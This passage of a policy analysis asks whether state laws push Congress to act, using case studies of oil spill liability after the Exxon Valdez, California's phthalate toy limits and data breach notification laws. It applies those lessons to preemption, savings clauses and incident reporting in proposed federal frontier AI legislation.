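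That clause protected less than it seemed to. After the *Exxon Valdez* spill, Washington State wrote rules on tanker crews' training, their English skills and the officers on watch. It also required ships in its waters to report certain accidents, even those elsewhere in the world. A trade association of tanker owners sued, and 13 foreign governments complained to the United States that separate state rules would cause confusion. In *U.S. v. Locke* (2000), the Supreme Court unanimously held that federal law preempted all four kinds of rules.

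The Court gave two reasons for reading Section 1018 narrowly. The clause sits in the part of the Oil Pollution Act on liability and compensation, so the Court limited it to those subjects. The clause also concerns only the effect of that act, so it couldn't protect state rules from an older federal law on tanker safety. Moorman and Stone had pointed out the second limit soon after the act passed.

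*Locke* makes the oil spill precedent less encouraging for supporters of a federal AI floor. Congress preserved state oil spill liability laws, which mostly determine who pays after an accident. The state AI laws mostly govern what companies must write, disclose and report, so they are closer to the Washington rules that the Supreme Court held preempted. A savings clause in an AI law should apply to the whole act, name incident reporting and safety frameworks, and specify whether it also protects state rules from other federal statutes.

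### Toys: Congress copied a limit that had not yet taken effect

California's phthalate bill passed narrowly in 2007, by 21 to 18 in the state Senate and 41 to 34 in the Assembly, according to the bill file *Children's Product Safety*. The law banned toys and child care products that contained more than 0.1 percent of any of three phthalates, starting January 1, 2009. It applied the same limit to three other phthalates, but only in products that were intended for children under three and that a child could put in their mouth.

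Congress passed the Consumer Product Safety Improvement Act in August 2008 because recalls of toys and other children's products had alarmed the public, as the Congressional Research Service's *Consumer Product Safety Improvement Act (CPSIA)* explains. The best-known recalls involved lead paint and loose magnets. The act's limit on phthalates would not have prevented those recalls, but it was available when Congress was writing a law on toy safety. After a cyberattack, Congress could similarly enact rules on biological weapons because state AI safety laws already contain them.

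Congress copied California's law closely. The Senate's version of the bill applied California's limits nationwide, and the final act kept the same six chemicals, 0.1 percent threshold and division into two groups of three. Crowell & Moring's *California's Retroactive Phthalates Ban Now Effective* describes the California law as similar in many respects to the federal section. Congress did make several changes that mattered to manufacturers.

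The federal law covered more products than California's. Its text, in Counsel Stack's *Prohibition on the sale of certain products containing phthalates*, applies the second group's limit to any children's toy that fits in the mouth, not only toys for children under three. California's law would have allowed a small plastic dinosaur containing 1 percent DINP, a phthalate in the second group, if it was made for six-year-olds, but the federal law banned it.

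Congress also made the second group's limits temporary. An expert panel had to study the health effects of phthalates and their substitutes, and the limits would last until the Consumer Product Safety Commission issued a final rule. The Commission issued that rule in October 2017, more than nine years after the act passed. The rule made one of the three limits permanent, ended the other two and added limits on four more phthalates.

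Expert review could help with the AI thresholds, since state legislators chose the figure of 50 casualties without much explanation. Congress could enact the state definitions now and require an agency to confirm or replace them after a study. But Congress would have to set a much shorter deadline and decide what happens if the agency misses it.

Nobody had yet had to comply with California's limits when Congress acted, because they took effect in January 2009, about six weeks before the federal ones. The European Union had adopted a similar restriction on the same six chemicals in 2005, so manufacturers that sold toys in Europe had some experience with it, but Illinois's AI audits have no such precedent.

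The federal limits displaced state phthalate limits that differed from them. A state can ask the Commission to exempt a stricter limit, but it must show that the limit would protect people significantly better without unduly burdening interstate commerce. California lost little at first, because the federal limits covered at least as many toys as its own.

California's law had required manufacturers to replace banned phthalates with the least toxic alternative. The federal act has no such requirement, but it lets states regulate any substitute that no federal standard specifically covers, an approach close to one-to-one preemption.

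The final act also allowed state attorneys general to enforce it and included protections for whistleblowers (Congressional Research Service, 2008). Its combination of a federal ceiling and state enforcement resembles the design of the FRONTIER Act.

The law's starting date caused an avoidable dispute. In November 2008, the Commission's general counsel concluded that the federal phthalate limits didn't apply to toys made before the limits took effect. A federal judge rejected that interpretation in early February 2009, days before the starting date, which left retailers with stock they had expected to sell. An AI law could cause the same problem if it didn't say whether developers must publish transparency reports for models they released before the law took effect.

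### Data breaches: many bills but no general law

California's breach law requires companies to tell state residents when an unauthorized person has acquired certain unencrypted data about them. In February 2005, ChoicePoint, a company that collected and sold personal data, revealed that criminals posing as legitimate customers had obtained records on well over 100,000 people. It notified only Californians at first, because no other state required notice, but notified people elsewhere after a public outcry.

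The state law had made the breach public, and other legislatures quickly wrote their own versions. A voter in Texas could learn from a breach letter that Californians had better protection. SB 53 is less likely to prompt other states to copy it because its incident reports are confidential and go only to officials.

Members of Congress responded to the ChoicePoint data breach with federal bills. One would have nullified many state notification laws, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Significant Federal and State Legislative Activity* (2005). *Senate Report 111-290* (2010), a committee report on another bill, noted that the Secret Service, the Federal Trade Commission and President George W. Bush's identity theft task force had all urged Congress to act.

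Senator Dianne Feinstein, who had supported the toy safety act, introduced a breach notification bill in five consecutive Congresses. Her 2011 bill competed with others that would also have displaced state law, according to Inside Privacy's *Feinstein Introduces Breach Notice Bill*. EDUCAUSE Review's *Data Breach Notification Legislation on the Agenda for 114th Congress* reports that a 2015 House bill would have replaced the laws of 47 states. In 2017, a breach at the credit reporting company Equifax exposed the data of roughly 147 million people. The breach led to more bills, but none became a general notification law, and by 2018 every state had its own.

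Preemption explains part of this failure. IAPP's *Data Security and Breach Notification Legislation Gaining Traction in Congress* lists it among the issues likely to affect one bill's prospects. But eWeek's *Congress Still AWOL on Data Breach Disclosures* attributes the failure of the early bills largely to committees fighting over jurisdiction. Those disputes would probably have continued even if every bill had protected state law.

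Legislators also disagreed about when a company should have to notify people. Some wanted notice only when a breach created a "significant" risk of identity theft, while others preferred a threshold of "reasonable" risk. This dispute was closely tied to preemption. If a company judged that a stolen customer list created little risk, a federal law with a high threshold might let it stay silent, and preemption would remove Californians' right under state law to be told. They would keep that right if the federal law only set a minimum.

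The leading bills would have preempted state law, so nobody can tell whether a bill setting only a federal minimum would have passed. Such a bill might have won over defenders of the state laws, but it would have given companies little reason to support it, since many wanted a federal law mainly to replace the patchwork of state laws. Preemption was therefore a serious obstacle to the bills and also one of the main reasons businesses supported them. The record doesn't show that preemption was the decisive cause of their failure.

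Congress did pass narrower notification rules. One covers records held by the Department of Veterans Affairs, and another, passed as part of the 2009 economic stimulus act, covers health records. Both rules applied to a defined group of organizations, and the health rule passed despite the disputes that had stopped general legislation because it was part of a larger bill. A short AI incident reporting law could have the same advantages.

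### Does Congress learn from state laws?

Political scientists call the spread of a policy between levels of government *vertical diffusion*. Their findings give little reason to expect Congress to act on a subject because states have. *Policy Attention in State and Nation* finds "little evidence" that changes in what states work on, taken together, affect what Congress pays attention to. Because this finding covers attention across many subjects, it doesn't rule out a strong effect from one prominent law.

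States appear to have more influence over the content of federal bills. *Vertical Diffusion and the Shifting Politics of Electronic Commerce* (2021) examines the long dispute over collecting sales tax from online retailers. Advocates pushed states to take increasingly aggressive steps to force Congress to act. The state policies influenced which options members of Congress considered in the early stages of lawmaking. Congress never passed the general law the states wanted, and in 2018 the Supreme Court let states require out-of-state sellers to collect the tax.

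AI legislation has followed that pattern so far. The state texts have shaped the House bills, but getting the votes to pass a bill is much harder than copying a state's text.

State laws can also make federal action less urgent. In *Bottom-Up Federalism*, Shipan and Volden (2006) tested a similar possibility on antismoking laws, which American cities often adopted before their states did. City laws could build momentum for a state law (a "snowball effect") or reduce demand for one (a "pressure valve"). They found the snowball effect in states with professional legislatures and strong health advocates, and the pressure valve effect elsewhere. State data breach laws may have reduced the pressure on Congress in the same way, because by the time of the Equifax breach nearly every American already had a right under state law to be notified of breaches.

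AI laws in only a few states could relieve the pressure on Congress to legislate, if developers follow the strictest state law everywhere. Senators could then treat the problem as solved until an incident showed that it wasn't.

The kind of disaster also matters. Birkland argues in *After Disaster* that outrage over the visible damage from the *Exxon Valdez* ended the oil deadlock, while the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant had less concrete results. The accident's effects were intangible, and nuclear politics was already highly polarized. The effects of the July attack on Hugging Face were also intangible, with no injuries or pictures of damage. An AI-directed attack that shut down hospitals would probably have a political effect closer to the oil spill's.

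*Coastal Oil Pollution* (Kurtz, 2004) argues that the 1990 act resulted from the oil spill combined with other short- and long-term factors, not from the spill alone, as is popularly believed. The sequence of events supports that view. Jones's bill already existed, the White House was paying more attention to the environment, and negotiations were still stalled more than a year after the spill. In June 1990, *Fresh Spills May Prod Lawmakers* (Crow, 1990) suggested that new tanker accidents off New York and Galveston might give Congress the push it needed.

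These three cases are useful for showing how a bill can succeed or fail, such as through the House floor vote that saved state oil laws, but they can't show how often a disaster leads Congress to adopt a state law. They are well-known fights in which a state law, a shock and a federal bill coincided, so they leave out the many disasters that produced no serious bill and that nobody wrote a history of. The rate also depends on what counts as a case. Counting by subject gives two laws from three cases, but counting by disaster would add the oil spills of the 1970s and the many large data breaches, and the share would be much lower.

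### Where AI differs

Oil, toy and data breach laws regulate far more companies than a frontier AI law would. The association that challenged Washington's tanker rules had 305 members with more than 2,000 ships, and breach laws apply to almost any business that keeps customer records. A small retailer with customers in 40 states has good reason to want a single breach law. Only about five companies train the most advanced AI models, so the argument that preemption saves companies money is weaker for AI.

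But one of five companies can also have more influence than one of 305 shipowners. Moorman and Stone report that before the oil act passed, at least four barge companies stopped carrying heavy oil to Maine, where their liability was unlimited. They quote an allegation that the companies were really punishing the state because its senator, George Mitchell, led the fight against preemption. Other ships could still deliver oil to Maine. If one of the five AI companies withdrew its best model from a state, customers there might have no close substitute, so a similar threat could put more pressure on legislators.

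A larger difference is that AI changes faster than the products covered by the earlier laws. A 0.1 percent limit on a phthalate means the same today as it did in 2008, a tanker can stay in service for decades, and an oil bill from 1975 was still a usable starting point in 1989. A computing threshold loses meaning as algorithms improve, so an AI bill might need new definitions after two years. Congress also couldn't wait nine years for an expert panel and a final rule, because the models under study would be long out of use.

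In slower-moving fields, the parts of laws that lasted best didn't depend on a particular technology. California's breach law, for example, requires notice when someone takes personal data by any method. A duty to report stolen model weights could last for the same reason.

National security played almost no part in the debates over toys and little part in those over oil. With AI, federal officials may have classified intelligence that a foreign government has stolen a model, and they may not want to share it with 50 attorneys general. They can also restrict a model under export controls, as they did with Fable 5, whereas no federal agency had comparable power over a state's phthalate limit. These are reasons to give the federal government the lead on some AI risks, but they don't show that states must stop requiring companies to publish safety frameworks.

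The security interest could still affect the state laws in court. Judges often start by assuming that Congress didn't mean to displace a state's ordinary powers. In *Locke*, the Supreme Court refused to make that assumption because the federal government had regulated shipping since the country's earliest years. Frontier AI has no comparable history of federal regulation yet. If federal agencies test, license and restrict these models for a decade, a judge might apply the same reasoning to California's reporting rules. An explicit savings clause would therefore become more important as federal regulation continued.
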